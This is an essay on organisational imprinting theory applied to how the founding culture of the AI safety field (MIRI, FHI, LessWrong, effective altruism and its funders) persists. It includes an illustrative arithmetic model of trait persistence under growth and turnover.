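# Founder imprinting and the persistence of AI safety's founding culture

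## What imprinting is and how AI safety was founded

In the sociology of organisations, imprinting is the process by which an organisation, an industry or a person's career takes on features of its surroundings during a short formative period and keeps them after the surroundings change. AI safety is the research field that tries to reduce risks from artificial intelligence, including the risk that systems more capable than people escape human control. Much of it began in two overlapping movements, effective altruism (EA) and the rationalist community. Members of EA use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. The rationalist community is a network that grew up around the online forum LessWrong and its interest in better reasoning and in dangers from AI. Companies, universities and governments now employ people to work on AI safety. How much of a small, committed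 founding community remains in a research field once the field is large?

The American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe raised the general form of this question in a 1965 chapter of the *Handbook of Organizations*, though he did not use the word "imprinting". He observed that industries tend to keep the structure of the period in which they arose. Farming took shape before the factory, and American farmers and their families still did most of the farm work in his day. *Social structure and the founding of organizations*, a 1986 reprint of part of the chapter, describes another example, construction, in some detail. The building trade took its form in European cities before the industrial revolution, with specialised craftsmen, subcontractors for each craft, craft unions, and a contract between firm and customer. That arrangement needed dense settlement, guild-like bodies that trained craftsmen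 outside their families, courts that enforced contracts, and workers free to move from job to job. Once those conditions existed, founders could set up such firms, the firms worked, and the form became the normal way to build.

Stinchcombe thought the form had survived partly because it still suits construction and partly because tradition and vested interests protect it. The example doesn't let us separate these two causes, and the same problem arises with AI safety. A belief the founders held in 2005 may be common today because newcomers inherited it, or because it is well supported and newcomers would have reached it anyway.

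Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik gave imprinting its usual definition in *Imprinting: Toward a Multilevel Theory* (2013). An entity goes through a sensitive period, a short transition in which outside influence can leave lasting marks. During that period it comes to reflect prominent features of its environment, and those features persist even though the environment later changes a good deal. This definition is stricter than the everyday idea that origins matter, because it excludes habits that a field picked up slowly over twenty years and habits that survive only because nothing around them has changed. Marquis and Tilcsik also allowed for more than one sensitive period, since an upheaval after the founding can open another.

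The organizations that founders can build depend on the resources available to them. Talking About Organizations' *Social Structure & Organizations*, a podcast guide to the 1965 chapter, lists the conditions that Stinchcombe thought decisive: the economy and technology of the time, the elites who control the necessary resources, and the labour market. Around 2000 the founders of AI safety had no academic discipline to recruit from and no established funder to apply to, so they found both people and money in unusual places.

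### The first organisations

Worry about AI is older than the field of AI safety. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, traces it through the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote about the consequences of automation in 1960, and I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Neither started an organisation, but in July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

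By MIRI's own account, its founders wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Over the next three years, Yudkowsky came to think that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute shifted most of its research to alignment. Its tax filings kept an older ambition, to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", until 2006. Today MIRI campaigns for a halt to AI development. The institute therefore developed the conviction it is known for after its founding, and if these changes happened during a sensitive period, that period lasted several years.

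The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with initial funding from James Martin, whose donation also set up the university school that housed it. Sandberg (2024), a long-serving member, recounts its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* and says his account is neither complete nor unbiased. FHI's first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. It had three salaried researchers besides the director, and they felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise. In 2009, Bostrom began a book on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential). Its chapter on AI outgrew the book, and only after that, from about 2010, did AI become a main topic at FHI. The chapter became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. FHI hired its first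 two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024.

FHI also contributed to the third founding institution. In November 2006 it helped start Overcoming Bias, a group blog written mainly by Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. In early 2009 Yudkowsky moved his posts to a new site, LessWrong. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* gives the month as February, while the EA Forum, the effective altruists' discussion site, gives early March. Some of LessWrong's first users came from SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky ran for transhumanists, people who hope to overcome human biological limits through technology.

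LessWrong was about human reasoning. *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) describes the theme the site took over from the earlier blog as moving one's beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. Rationalists treat a probability as a measure of what a person knows, so they consider "a 10% chance of nuclear war this century" meaningful even though the century happens only once, and they think a person can be better or worse at making such estimates. They weigh decisions by expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so an unlikely event deserves attention if its consequences are large enough. A reader who accepts both ideas is ready to take an argument about superintelligent machines seriously without direct evidence of such machines.

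Yudkowsky was aiming for that readiness, and MIRI lists his posts among his efforts to build the field. LessWrong spread the ideas and also supplied staff. In its report on 2009, the Singularity Institute called the forum "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and said that many of its visiting fellows had first found the organisation there.

Effective altruism started from ethics. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer asked his readers to imagine a child drowning in a shallow pond. Most people think they must wade in, even if it ruins a good suit. If so, Singer argued, they must also give up luxuries to save people dying of poverty far away, since distance makes no moral difference. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who also worked at FHI, applied the argument to his own life. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, he calculated that one charity could cure a person of blindness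 for about £24, and that if he lived on a student's budget throughout an academic career, he could give away roughly £1 million, enough for about 42,000 cures. In November 2009 he launched Giving What We Can with William MacAskill and Bernadette Young, for people willing to pledge a substantial share of their income. It had 23 founding members, and 15 years later it counted nearly 10,000 people who had pledged a tenth of their income.

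The link to AI came through Bostrom, who argued in 2003 that the future could hold so many happy lives that losing it would be far worse than any present harm. Anyone who accepts Singer's claim that distance in space does not matter can extend it to distance in time, and preventing extinction then competes with curing blindness as a cause. Effective altruists were divided over this step. In their first survey, in 2014, 71% of respondents supported work on global poverty and 54% supported at least one of the far future, AI risk and existential risk. Respondents could choose several causes.

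By then the two communities shared people and events. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, published an essay in July 2013 that listed four focus areas of effective altruism and placed AI safety within one of them, the long-term future. The same year, staff from MIRI, GiveWell and Giving What We Can met at the first EA Summit, a week-long event in the San Francisco Bay Area where Singer and the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn gave keynotes. The communities still had different core commitments, since rationalists didn't have to accept any special duty to strangers and effective altruists could spend their whole lives working on malaria.

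### Money and a university centre

Thiel and Tallinn were the main funders in the early years. *Timeline of AI safety* describes the field in that period as close to transhumanism. Martin's money, given through his school, made up 60% of FHI's funding up to 2016. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants through the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just gathered AI researchers in Puerto Rico for a conference on safety.

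Open Philanthropy then became a much steadier source of funding. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had founded in 2007 to find out which charities work best, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* had announced in May 2016 that AI risk would be a major priority for the year. He had surveyed the existing organisations and reported that most had connections to effective altruism and that few of their staff had much experience in mainstream machine learning.

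Karnofsky first encountered the idea in 2007 and doubted it, chiefly because people with relevant expertise did not seem worried. In an essay that Open Philanthropy published in September 2016, he explained that he had expected the experts to have good reasons for their calm, but had come to believe that no established field held the relevant expertise. He wrote that the attention the problem had received came to a significant degree from effective altruists, whom he now regarded as the closest thing his organisation had to a "peer group". A large funder with other convictions might have pulled the young field in a new direction, but Karnofsky had already moved towards the founders' view before the large grants began, and he chose them as colleagues.

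Large grants changed the scale of the work. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. In 2017 it gave MIRI another $3.75 million and gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. FHI received £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was more than five times what the Martin School had provided between 2006 and 2014, although a university hiring freeze left much of it unspent.

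Karnofsky also wanted leading machine-learning researchers to take part, and Stuart Russell, one of the best known, already had. Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook for AI students. In August 2016 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced its launch under his direction with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) described the centre's subject as value alignment, which means training AI systems to learn what a person really wants, whereas older methods rely on what programmers wrote down at the start. *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Open Philanthropy, 2016) explained that the funder supported the centre partly because an academic centre would help to establish AI safety as a research field and make it easier for researchers to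 enter.

Russell's centre offered a way into the field through doctoral study and professional standing in computer science, which neither LessWrong nor a giving pledge could provide. Russell and his centre also had ties to those communities. The 2009 edition of his textbook cited Yudkowsky, he gave the keynote at a conference that FHI hosted in Oxford in 2013, and in 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for the centre with a grant that now stands at $11,955,246. Other researchers came from industry. In June 2016, four of them and two university researchers published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which set out the subject in the language of machine learning. Its first-named author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

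### Eight founding traits

AI safety was founded in layers over about sixteen years. The first layer was transhumanist, the next was rationalist and effective altruist, and the last was academic. The founding culture is the beliefs, values, habits and ways of choosing people that the first members shared. It is too large to trace as a whole, but its separate features, or founding traits, are easier to follow.

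| Founding trait | What it looked like in the founding years |
|---|---|
| Who joins | Readers of LessWrong and people active in effective altruism; few with long experience in machine learning |
| Moral commitments | A duty to do as much good as possible, for distant strangers and for future people |
| Beliefs about catastrophic risk | Smarter-than-human AI could end human life unless someone solves alignment first |
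| Research agendas | Philosophy and abstract mathematics about future systems; from 2016 also value alignment at Berkeley |
| Habits of reasoning and publishing | Explicit probabilities and expected value; long blog posts and forum debate alongside academic papers |
| Funding | A few rich donors, most of them from the technology industry, then one large foundation |
| Location | Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area, Berkeley above all |
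| The name people give themselves | Transhumanist, rationalist, effective altruist |

These traits can change separately. A doctoral student who joined Russell's centre in 2017 worked in the city where MIRI has its office, on money from MIRI's funder, but did not need to share the founders' ethics. Names have proved especially easy to change. MacAskill recalls in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* that the term won a vote among 17 people in December 2011, and that he had expected it to serve only as part of a charity's legal name. MIRI dropped "Singularity" from its name in 2013. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving and told readers of the EA Forum that its relationship with effective altruism would stay the same.

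## Why founding traits last, fade or change their use

Open Philanthropy kept its ties to effective altruism when it changed its name. Stinchcombe gave three reasons why an organisational form might outlast the period that produced it. The form may still be the best way to do the job. Tradition, vested interests and ideology may protect it. Or it may have no competitor strong enough to force a change.

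All three reasons can apply to a single habit. AI safety researchers have long published on forums such as LessWrong as well as in academic papers. They may do so because comments arrive within hours, while a journal takes months. Senior researchers who made their names on a forum may also prefer to hire people whose posts they have read, which gives newcomers a reason to post. And in the early years few journals wanted papers about superintelligent machines, so the forums had little competition. Someone who sees only that the habit has lasted can't tell which reason kept it going, but the reason affects whether it will continue. Faster journals would remove the forums' advantage in speed but wouldn't change whom senior researchers prefer to hire.

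Later sociologists added inertia and institutionalisation as explanations. Inertia arises because an organisation that wants to work differently has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and renegotiate with its funders, so it may keep an old arrangement that nobody particularly likes. Institutionalisation, as the sociologist Philip Selznick used the word, happens when members come to value a way of working for its own sake as well as for its usefulness. *Theorizing Historical Processes* (Marquis, 2019) gives the example of China's state-owned enterprises. In the planned economy they had no real market to sell to, so they concentrated on production and paid little attention to sales and marketing. Managers absorbed those priorities and kept them after the market reforms.

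In *Historicizing Entrepreneurial Imprinting*, Favero, Finotto and Moretti (2016) complained that researchers had mostly assumed imprinting was at work without trying to explain it. In their account, founders have a "cognitive frame", a scheme for making sense of ambiguous signals. They spread it through the firm and resist change, while other members may promote frames of their own. A founding trait lasts as long as its supporters keep prevailing over these rivals. This complicates the case of AI safety, because several founders stayed for a very long time. Bostrom, for example, directed FHI from its opening until its closure in 2024. Persistence after a founder has left is much better evidence of an imprint than persistence while he is still in charge, which may only show that he is doing his job.

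### How a whole field keeps a trait

Unlike a company, a research field has no payroll or management, so a founding trait survives only if new people and organisations keep adopting it.

Newcomers can come to share a group's trait through selection or socialisation. Selection means the group recruits people who already have the trait, or loses those who lack it. Socialisation means newcomers learn it from existing members. Suppose everyone at a research institute attaches probabilities to their forecasts. If the institute hires LessWrong readers, they probably did this before they arrived, which is selection. If it hires physicists who pick up the habit from colleagues, that is socialisation. Selection doesn't require a deliberate policy, because people tend to associate with people like themselves, a tendency sociologists call homophily. For example, a manager who asks friends to suggest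 candidates will get candidates who resemble those friends.

Each channel has its own weak point. Selection depends on a steady supply of people who already have the trait, and a field that grows quickly may run out of them. Socialisation depends on contact between old and new members, which becomes scarce when newcomers greatly outnumber old members.

New organisations, which were Stinchcombe's main interest, can also preserve founding traits by copying older ones. The building trade could keep its medieval form even if no medieval firm survived, because each new master builder set up in the way that builders normally did. Someone who starts an AI safety organisation today also needs a model for how to choose problems, whom to hire and what to put in a grant application. The older organisations are the obvious model, and the new founder may well have worked in one. A funder that has already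 supported a dozen such organisations will also find another one easier to assess than a newcomer with an unfamiliar structure.

A person or an organisation can acquire a founding trait by copying others who carry it, without having lived through the conditions that produced it. This is called secondhand imprinting. Every organisation has its own sensitive period when it starts. For an AI safety organisation founded in 2018, the surroundings in that period included MIRI, FHI and Open Philanthropy, so it could take on a trait from the early 2000s even if none of its staff had been in the field at the time. *What's Past Is Prologue* (Simsek, Fox and Heavey, 2015), a review of imprinting research, lists existing organisations among the main sources of imprints, along with the wider environment and individuals or groups.

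Secondhand imprinting probably spreads vocabulary, formats and research agendas more readily than moral commitments. An outsider copying an institute can see how it writes its reports and which research problems it lists on its website, but cannot easily see why its founders cared about those problems. An organisation several steps removed from the founders could therefore write much like MIRI and study similar problems, even if its staff had ordinary reasons for working there.

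### Path dependence and cohort effects

The past can also shape the present through path dependence, which is different from imprinting. An early event, often a minor one, starts a process that reinforces itself, so each step makes the path harder to leave. The standard example, from the economist Paul David, is the QWERTY keyboard, which has lasted more than a century although, in David's view, it was not the most efficient layout. Typists learned it because the machines had it, and manufacturers built it because typists knew it, so each additional typist strengthened both reasons.

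Marquis distinguishes imprinting from path dependence. For an imprint, the conditions of the sensitive period matter most, and their effect then stays stable or slowly weakens. In path dependence, the starting conditions matter much less than the long chain of events that follows, and the effect grows over time. Path dependence also stops if the reinforcement stops, whereas an imprint is supposed to persist without any.

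The contrast is useful but too sharp. A gosling carries its attachment to its mother within itself, but an organisation's habits last only as long as people practise them, so they always need some upkeep. Real cases also mix the two processes. QWERTY's inventors were looking for a layout that would reduce delays on early typewriters, whose type bars were slow to fall back and tended to collide. Typists' habits then kept the layout in use on later machines that didn't have this problem. Marquis sees the same sequence in the permanent jobs and equal pay of China's state enterprises, which the planned economy produced and the employees who benefited then defended.

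Among AI safety's founding traits, location looks most like path dependence. Marquis mentions Silicon Valley, where a few electronics pioneers, including William Hewlett, David Packard and William Shockley, drew in people and resources, and the resulting firms attracted more firms. Similarly, a safety researcher may move to Berkeley to be near other safety researchers, which makes the city slightly more attractive to the next one. This would continue even if nobody remembered why the first organisations settled there.

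A cohort effect is a resemblance among people or organisations that started at about the same time and had similar experiences afterwards. Generation X and the millennials are examples. Marquis cites research finding that Chinese organisations founded between 1949 and 1979 promote staff by different rules from those founded between 1980 and 1994. Shared memories and later experiences both help to keep a cohort alike. Studies of attitudes to gender roles, for instance, have found that what people learned later in life mattered in addition to their generation's starting point.

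In AI safety, a cohort effect would mean that people who joined in 2010 resemble one another and differ from people who joined in 2023. The field could then change completely without anyone changing their mind, because later cohorts replaced earlier ones. An imprint on the field would instead persist through that turnover, so people who joined in 2023 would also have the traits of 2010. The two are easy to confuse when looking only at veterans, because a veteran who still thinks as he did in 2010 fits both descriptions.

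Marquis and Qiao (2025) have since proposed a larger scheme in *History matters for organizations*. They divide the past into short "junctures", in which organisations form lasting structures, routines and cultures, and longer, calmer periods in which a juncture's influence strengthens, holds steady or weakens. Combining one juncture with one such period gives six ideal types: imprinting, path dependence, cohort effects, inertial decay, path stability and dissipation. The scheme is useful in practice because it separates how a trait arose from what happened to it afterwards. To answer both questions, a researcher needs observations from the years between the trait's origin and the present. If nearly everyone in a field held a belief in 2010 and half of them hold it in 2025, the belief may have declined steadily, or it may have dropped after a single event and been stable since.

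### Later layers, decay and new uses

The zoologist Konrad Lorenz, whose work in the 1930s gave social scientists the idea of imprinting, studied goslings that had met either their mother or him first after hatching. He put them in a box, away from both, and when released they reliably followed whichever of the two they had met first. Organisations keep their imprints less reliably. Marquis and Tilcsik stressed that an imprint can last without being permanent. According to Favero and colleagues, when an organisation passes through later sensitive periods, an imprint may persist (perhaps with a new function), become stronger, decay, or combine with newer imprints into something different.

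Later sensitive periods open when an organisation goes through a major transition, such as its first sale of shares to the public or a change in its main business. *Imprinting beyond the founding phase* (De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips, 2020) examines the result in an ethnography of a social venture whose founders left soon after starting it. The original imprint survived their departure because it was reinforced from below. The venture then went through re-imprinting, which changed parts of the old imprint and coupled new elements to it. De Cuyper and colleagues call the outcome a "sedimented" imprint, in which the first layer remains but its function and outward form change. A single venture can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a founding trait can outlast its founders by changing form, which a simple count of who still has the trait would miss.

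AI safety is an obvious candidate for sedimentation because it has transhumanist, rationalist, effective altruist and academic layers. A researcher might use the language of machine learning, as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does, and still work on the danger that worried the rationalists. But the idea of repeated sensitive periods also makes the theory harder to refute, because researchers can attribute any trait that lasts to the founding and any trait that changes to another sensitive period. To avoid this, they have to identify the sensitive period independently, for example from a sudden change in money, staff or law, before checking whether the trait changed.

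Founding traits can fade simply because people forget them. Favero and colleagues list other causes, including poor performance, changes in management and the search for knowledge far from what the organisation's members already know. Each of these gives them a reason or a chance to compare the inherited way of doing things with an alternative.

Marquis describes a case from his research with Kunyuan Qiao. Under Mao Zedong, the Chinese Communist Party taught its members to regard foreign capitalists as exploiters and to value national self-reliance. After 1978 the party accepted private business and foreign capital, and some members became entrepreneurs. Those who carried the older ideology were less inclined to take their firms abroad or work with foreigners. Their reluctance weakened as they dealt with the reforming government, joined industry networks it had set up and saw it support international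 business. Experience weakened only the part of the imprint that it contradicted. In an exploratory analysis, the same entrepreneurs still gave more to charity than others, in keeping with the party's teaching about devotion to society.

Some traits of AI safety's founding culture could likewise fade while others last. A researcher who finds that abstract mathematics has little to offer for current systems might drop that research agenda but still believe that AI could end human life and still reason in expected values. Evidence about one founding trait is therefore a poor guide to the others, even when the same people brought them all into the field.

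A founding trait can also grow stronger. An organisation that has invested heavily in a strategy may invest more to justify what it has already spent, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. Its members may also get better at a method through practice, which makes the method more worthwhile to them. Such growth makes it harder to tell imprinting from path dependence. Marquis separates the two partly by the direction in which they change over time, but if imprints can amplify too, a growing trait doesn't rule out imprinting. A further test is whether the growth depends on how many other people have the trait, as the spread of a keyboard layout depends on how many people use it.

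Exaptation is the use of an inherited trait for a purpose it did not originally serve. The term comes from evolutionary biology. Feathers, the usual example, probably evolved for warmth or display, and birds' ancestors only later used them to fly. Organizations can do this too. Banks that had learned to manage scattered branches because of the conditions at their founding were later more inclined to buy banks in other states.

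LessWrong's use as a recruitment channel is only a partial example of a founding trait changing its use, since Yudkowsky had hoped for something of the sort from the start. A clearer example would be a government office that set its budget using explicit probabilities of disaster, a practice it took from people who began it as an exercise in overcoming their own biases. The office's use of the practice would be evidence of the founders' influence, but its values could be quite different from theirs.

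### Other reasons why a trait might last

A trait that has lasted need not be an imprint, and the most important rival explanation is that it is useful. Stinchcombe's *Constructing Social Theories* distinguishes functional explanations, which account for a practice by what it does now, from historicist ones, which account for it by the fact that it already existed and reproduces itself. AI systems are far more capable today than when MIRI and FHI began, so evidence that the founders didn't have may lead a newcomer to believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

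Both kinds of explanation can be true at once. QWERTY is useful to a typist today because everyone else learned it too. Similarly, stating one's probability of catastrophe is convenient in a conversation with AI safety researchers partly because the practice has lasted long enough for them to know how to use such a number.

A founding trait may also last because the original recruitment channel is still open. If LessWrong keeps sending readers into AI safety every year, the field will keep its founders' habits of reasoning even if it cannot pass them on, because the site will supply new people who already have them. On the strict definition this isn't an imprint on the field, since the relevant part of the environment has not changed. Similarly, if organisations keep a research agenda while one large foundation pays for it, the agenda can be tested as an imprint only when the foundation stops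 paying. In both cases the channel or the funder has lasted from the founding years, but a survey of people's beliefs would not measure it.

Studies of survivors usually make persistence look stronger than it was. Suppose half of 100 organisations keep a founding trait and half drop it. Twenty years later, 30 of those that kept it are still open, but only 10 of those that dropped it are. A study of the 40 survivors would find the trait in three-quarters of them, though only half of the original 100 kept it. The bias reverses if organisations that keep the trait are more likely to close, so its direction needs checking in each case. It is more predictable for individuals, because people who come to disagree with a field's central beliefs are more likely to leave, and a survey of the field won't reach them.

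A related bias comes from how researchers choose what to study. Favero and colleagues quote the business historians Matthias Kipping and Behlül Üsdiken, who objected that imprinting studies take "a view back from the present to a kind of stylized past" and neglect what happened in between. A historian who looks for the origins of a feature that exists today will nearly always find some, but has no reason to look for the origins of features that vanished. A study of AI safety can avoid this bias by first listing the founders' traits, including the awkward ones, and then tracing what happened to each. Transhumanism belongs on the list even if few people in the field now use the word.

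Stinchcombe wrote about whole industries, but most later studies, as Marquis observes, have looked at single organisations. Marquis and Tilcsik pointed out that research on the marks individual founders leave on industries was especially scarce. Findings about single organisations may not hold for a field, because a field can lose a founding trait that all its original organisations have kept if newer organisations without it become the majority.

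### What each mechanism should produce in a growing field

Most of these mechanisms can preserve a founding trait, so its survival alone doesn't identify the cause. They differ in who should have the trait, when those people acquired it and what would make it disappear. The expectations below follow from how each mechanism works; nobody has tested them as a set.

| Mechanism | What to expect in a growing research field | What would count against it |
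|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | People who had no contact with the founding communities have the trait too | Only people with ties to those communities have it |
| Vested interests and ideology | The trait is strongest where jobs or reputations depend on it | People with nothing at stake hold to it just as firmly |
| Lack of competition | The trait declines soon after universities, companies or governments offer an alternative | It holds its own against attractive alternatives |
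| Selection | Newcomers have the trait on arrival, and its share follows the mix of recruitment channels | Newcomers arrive without it and acquire it later |
| Socialisation | Newcomers acquire the trait over time, especially alongside older members | Time in the field makes no difference |
| Secondhand imprinting | New organisations resemble the ones their founders worked in or copied | Resemblance doesn't follow such links |
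| Path dependence | The trait strengthens as more people adopt it | It weakens as the field grows |
| Cohort effect | People who joined in the same years resemble each other and differ from other cohorts | Year of entry makes no difference |
| Later sensitive period | The trait changes after an upheaval that researchers can date independently, with traces of the old form remaining | It changes gradually, with no upheaval nearby |
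| Imprint decay | The trait weakens even among long-standing members, and faster after failures or changes of leader | Long-standing members keep it, and its share falls only because newcomers lack it |
| Exaptation | The practice stays the same while people give new reasons for it | The practice disappears when the old reasons do |

Researchers need to observe the same people or organisations over several years to distinguish imprint decay from the arrival of newcomers. They also need to know what people believed before joining to distinguish selection from socialisation. A single survey of the field provides neither kind of evidence, although asking when and how respondents entered can help. For example, respondents who came through effective altruism might hold a belief more often than those who came through a computer science degree. If that gap is as wide among ten-year veterans as among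 recent arrivals, selection is the likelier cause. A narrower gap among veterans would suggest socialisation, unless the people who didn't fit in had already left.

Usefulness is probably the hardest mechanism to test, because testing it requires finding people who reached the founders' conclusions independently. Such people were easier to find in 2005 than now. A machine-learning researcher who has never opened LessWrong may well have read *Superintelligence*, or studied under someone who had.

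## A model of founding culture under growth and turnover

When a field takes in many newcomers every year, a founding trait can become less common even if no veteran gives it up. The size of the decline depends on how many people join and leave, how many newcomers already have the trait, and how many pick it up from colleagues. Psychologists have studied turnover by replacing the members of small laboratory groups one at a time, but nobody can run a thirty-year experiment on a research field. A formal model at least lets researchers work out the combined effect of these processes.

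*Culture and Demography in Organizations* (Harrison and Carroll, 2006) develops a computer simulation that the two organisation theorists first published in 1991. They thought that research on company culture had paid too much attention to socialisation and too little to who joins and who leaves. Each employee in the simulation has an "enculturation" score, which measures how well they fit the culture management wants. The simulation follows these scores as people join, influence one another and leave.

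Managers hire from a pool of applicants whose scores vary. If managers are selective, for example by interviewing each candidate several times, newcomers start with higher scores. If they need people urgently and take almost anyone, newcomers' scores are much like the pool's.

After that, socialisation changes the scores. Colleagues pull an employee towards their own level, which may be high or low, while management pulls everyone towards its ideal through training, bonuses and company retreats. Newcomers are easier to influence than long-serving employees. Finally, employees who fit badly are more likely to leave, an effect Harrison and Carroll call alienation. Colleagues may ignore them or give them the unpleasant jobs until they quit.

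Cultures in the simulation were robust even though members kept leaving, and Harrison and Carroll described an organisation's culture as "quite surprisingly, very static". Fast growth and high turnover, which managers tend to see as threats to a culture, did not necessarily weaken it. This is because, under the simulation's rules, newcomers who don't yet fit are also the easiest for colleagues and managers to influence, and many of those who leave are misfits.

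Harrison and Carroll also used the model to study how two cultures combine after a merger. LaPlante (2006) reported in an article for Stanford's business school that selective hiring, socialisation by management and alienation had the strongest effects in mergers. Carroll cautioned in the article that the result about alienation rested on "specific assumptions in a theoretical model". Kitts and Trowbridge (2007), in *Shape up or ship out*, ran finer-grained experiments on a model of this kind to see which assumptions produced its behaviour and how widely the published conclusions held.

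A research field has no management, so it lacks one of the three processes that mattered most in the merged companies. A large funder or a popular training programme might partly take management's place, but neither can organise activities such as retreats for the whole field. Selective recruitment and the departure of misfits need no central authority, so they are probably a better guide to how AI safety might keep a founding trait.

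### A simpler model

The model below uses simple arithmetic to illustrate how growth, recruitment and learning interact. Its numbers are invented, and it is much cruder than Harrison and Carroll's model. In the model, each member of a field either has a founding trait or lacks it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Share of members who have the trait | 90% at the start |
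| g | Yearly growth of the field | 25% |
| q | Share of members who leave each year | 10% |
| r | Share of recruits who have the trait when they arrive | 30% |
| c | Strength of socialisation, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

A hypothetical field has 1,000 members, of whom 900 believe that AI could end human life. During the year 100 people leave. They hold the belief at the same rate as everyone else, so 810 of the 900 people who stay are believers. The field grows by 25%, to 1,250, which requires 350 recruits. Of these, 105 already hold the belief. The other 245 can learn it only from colleagues who hold it, so each has a chance of c multiplied by s, or 45%, of adopting it. About 110 do. The field now has roughly 1,025 believers, and their share has fallen from 90% to 82%.

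In general, recruits make up a share h = (g + q)/(1 + g) of next year's members, which is 28% here. The share of members with the trait next year is then

(1 − h)s + h[r + (1 − r)cs]

The first part of the formula covers the members who stayed, and the second part covers the recruits. Inside the square brackets, r is the share of recruits who brought the trait with them, and (1 − r)cs is the share who learned it. Economists use a similar expression for how children acquire cultural traits. In the models that Bisin and Verdier (2023) review, a child acquires a trait from its parents or else picks one up from the wider population.

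Repeating the calculation gives a believer share of 62% after five years and 52% after ten. By then the field has about 9,300 members, only about 350 of whom were there at the start, and the number of believers has risen from 900 to more than 4,800. A veteran who said the founders' ideas had spread widely and a newcomer who said about half the field didn't share them would both be right.

The share stops falling once recruits, after learning from their colleagues, have the trait as often as existing members do. This happens when s equals r + (1 − r)cs, which gives a long-run share of r/(1 − (1 − r)c), or 46% in the example. Growth and departures don't appear in this expression, so they affect only how quickly the field approaches its long-run share.

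| Yearly growth | Recruits among next year's members | Share with the trait after 5 years | After 10 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 77% | 69% | 46% |
| 25% | 28% | 62% | 52% | 46% |
| 100% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 46% |

So the share falls slightly further over five years in a field that doubles every year than over ten years in a field that grows by a quarter every year. A founding trait that is still common in a slow-growing field may simply have had less time to fade.

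Learning raises the trait's long-run share from 30%, the proportion of recruits who arrive with it, to 46%. Learning alone cannot preserve the trait unless it works perfectly. If r were zero and c less than 1, each group of recruits would meet fewer people with the trait than the previous group did, and the trait would eventually disappear.

The long-run share doesn't depend on the starting share either, so a field that began with 10% believers would also end up at 46%. Under the strict definition of imprinting, then, the effect of the founders' near-unanimity halves about every three and a half years. To have a permanent effect, founders would have to influence r or c, for instance by setting up a forum that keeps supplying recruits who think as they did.

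### Recruits who come through members' networks

In the example, 30% of recruits have the trait no matter how the field changes. This assumption would be reasonable if all recruits came from a large outside pool, such as computer science graduates who answer an advertisement. But members also recruit friends, former students and people they know from a forum, and homophily makes these recruits resemble the members who recruited them.

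To capture this, let r = a + bs, where a is the share of recruits who would have the trait even if no current member did, and b measures how closely recruits resemble members. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, 82% of recruits have the trait when 90% of members do, and 50% have it when 50% of members do. To isolate the effect, suppose also that nobody learns the trait after joining, so c = 0.

With annual growth of 25% and annual departures of 10%, the share then falls from 90% to about 72% after ten years and eventually settles at a/(1 − b), or 50%. If b is zero, so that networks play no part and 10% of recruits have the trait every year, the share falls to 13% after ten years and eventually settles at 10%. Networks therefore make a large difference over a decade, which is roughly how long AI safety has been a paid profession.

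Selection through networks also combines with socialisation in a way that is hard to guess from either one alone.

| How recruits come to have the trait | Share after 10 years | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% arrive with it; nobody learns it | 13% | 10% |
| 10% arrive with it; others can learn it (c = 0.5) | 32% | 18% |
| Recruits come through networks; nobody learns it | 72% | 50% |
| Recruits come through networks; others can learn it (c = 0.5) | 90% | 90% |

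When both processes operate, the share of members with the trait stays at its original level however much the field grows. Members mostly bring in people who already have the trait, about half of the few recruits who lack it acquire it from colleagues, and the recruits then bring in others like themselves. The founders' 90% doesn't cause this persistence, because a field with the same networks and the same strength of learning would rise to 90% from a much lower starting share, though over decades. The starting share has a permanent effect only in special cases, such as when recruits are exactly as likely as current members to have the trait (a = 0, b = 1, c = 0), in which case the field stays at its starting share.

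If a survey finds a trait in 72% of a field's members, that share could be falling or stable. The field could be the network-recruited one in its tenth year, on its way down to 50%. Or it could be one in which 56% of recruits arrive with the trait and half-strength socialisation passes it to enough of the others to hold the share at 72% indefinitely. Asking recent recruits what they believed before they joined would help distinguish the two, since about 68% of that year's recruits would have arrived with the trait in the first field and 56% in the second. But the stable field has the lower figure, so predicting whether the share will last would also require measuring how much recruits learn after they join.

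### Unequal departures and unequal influence

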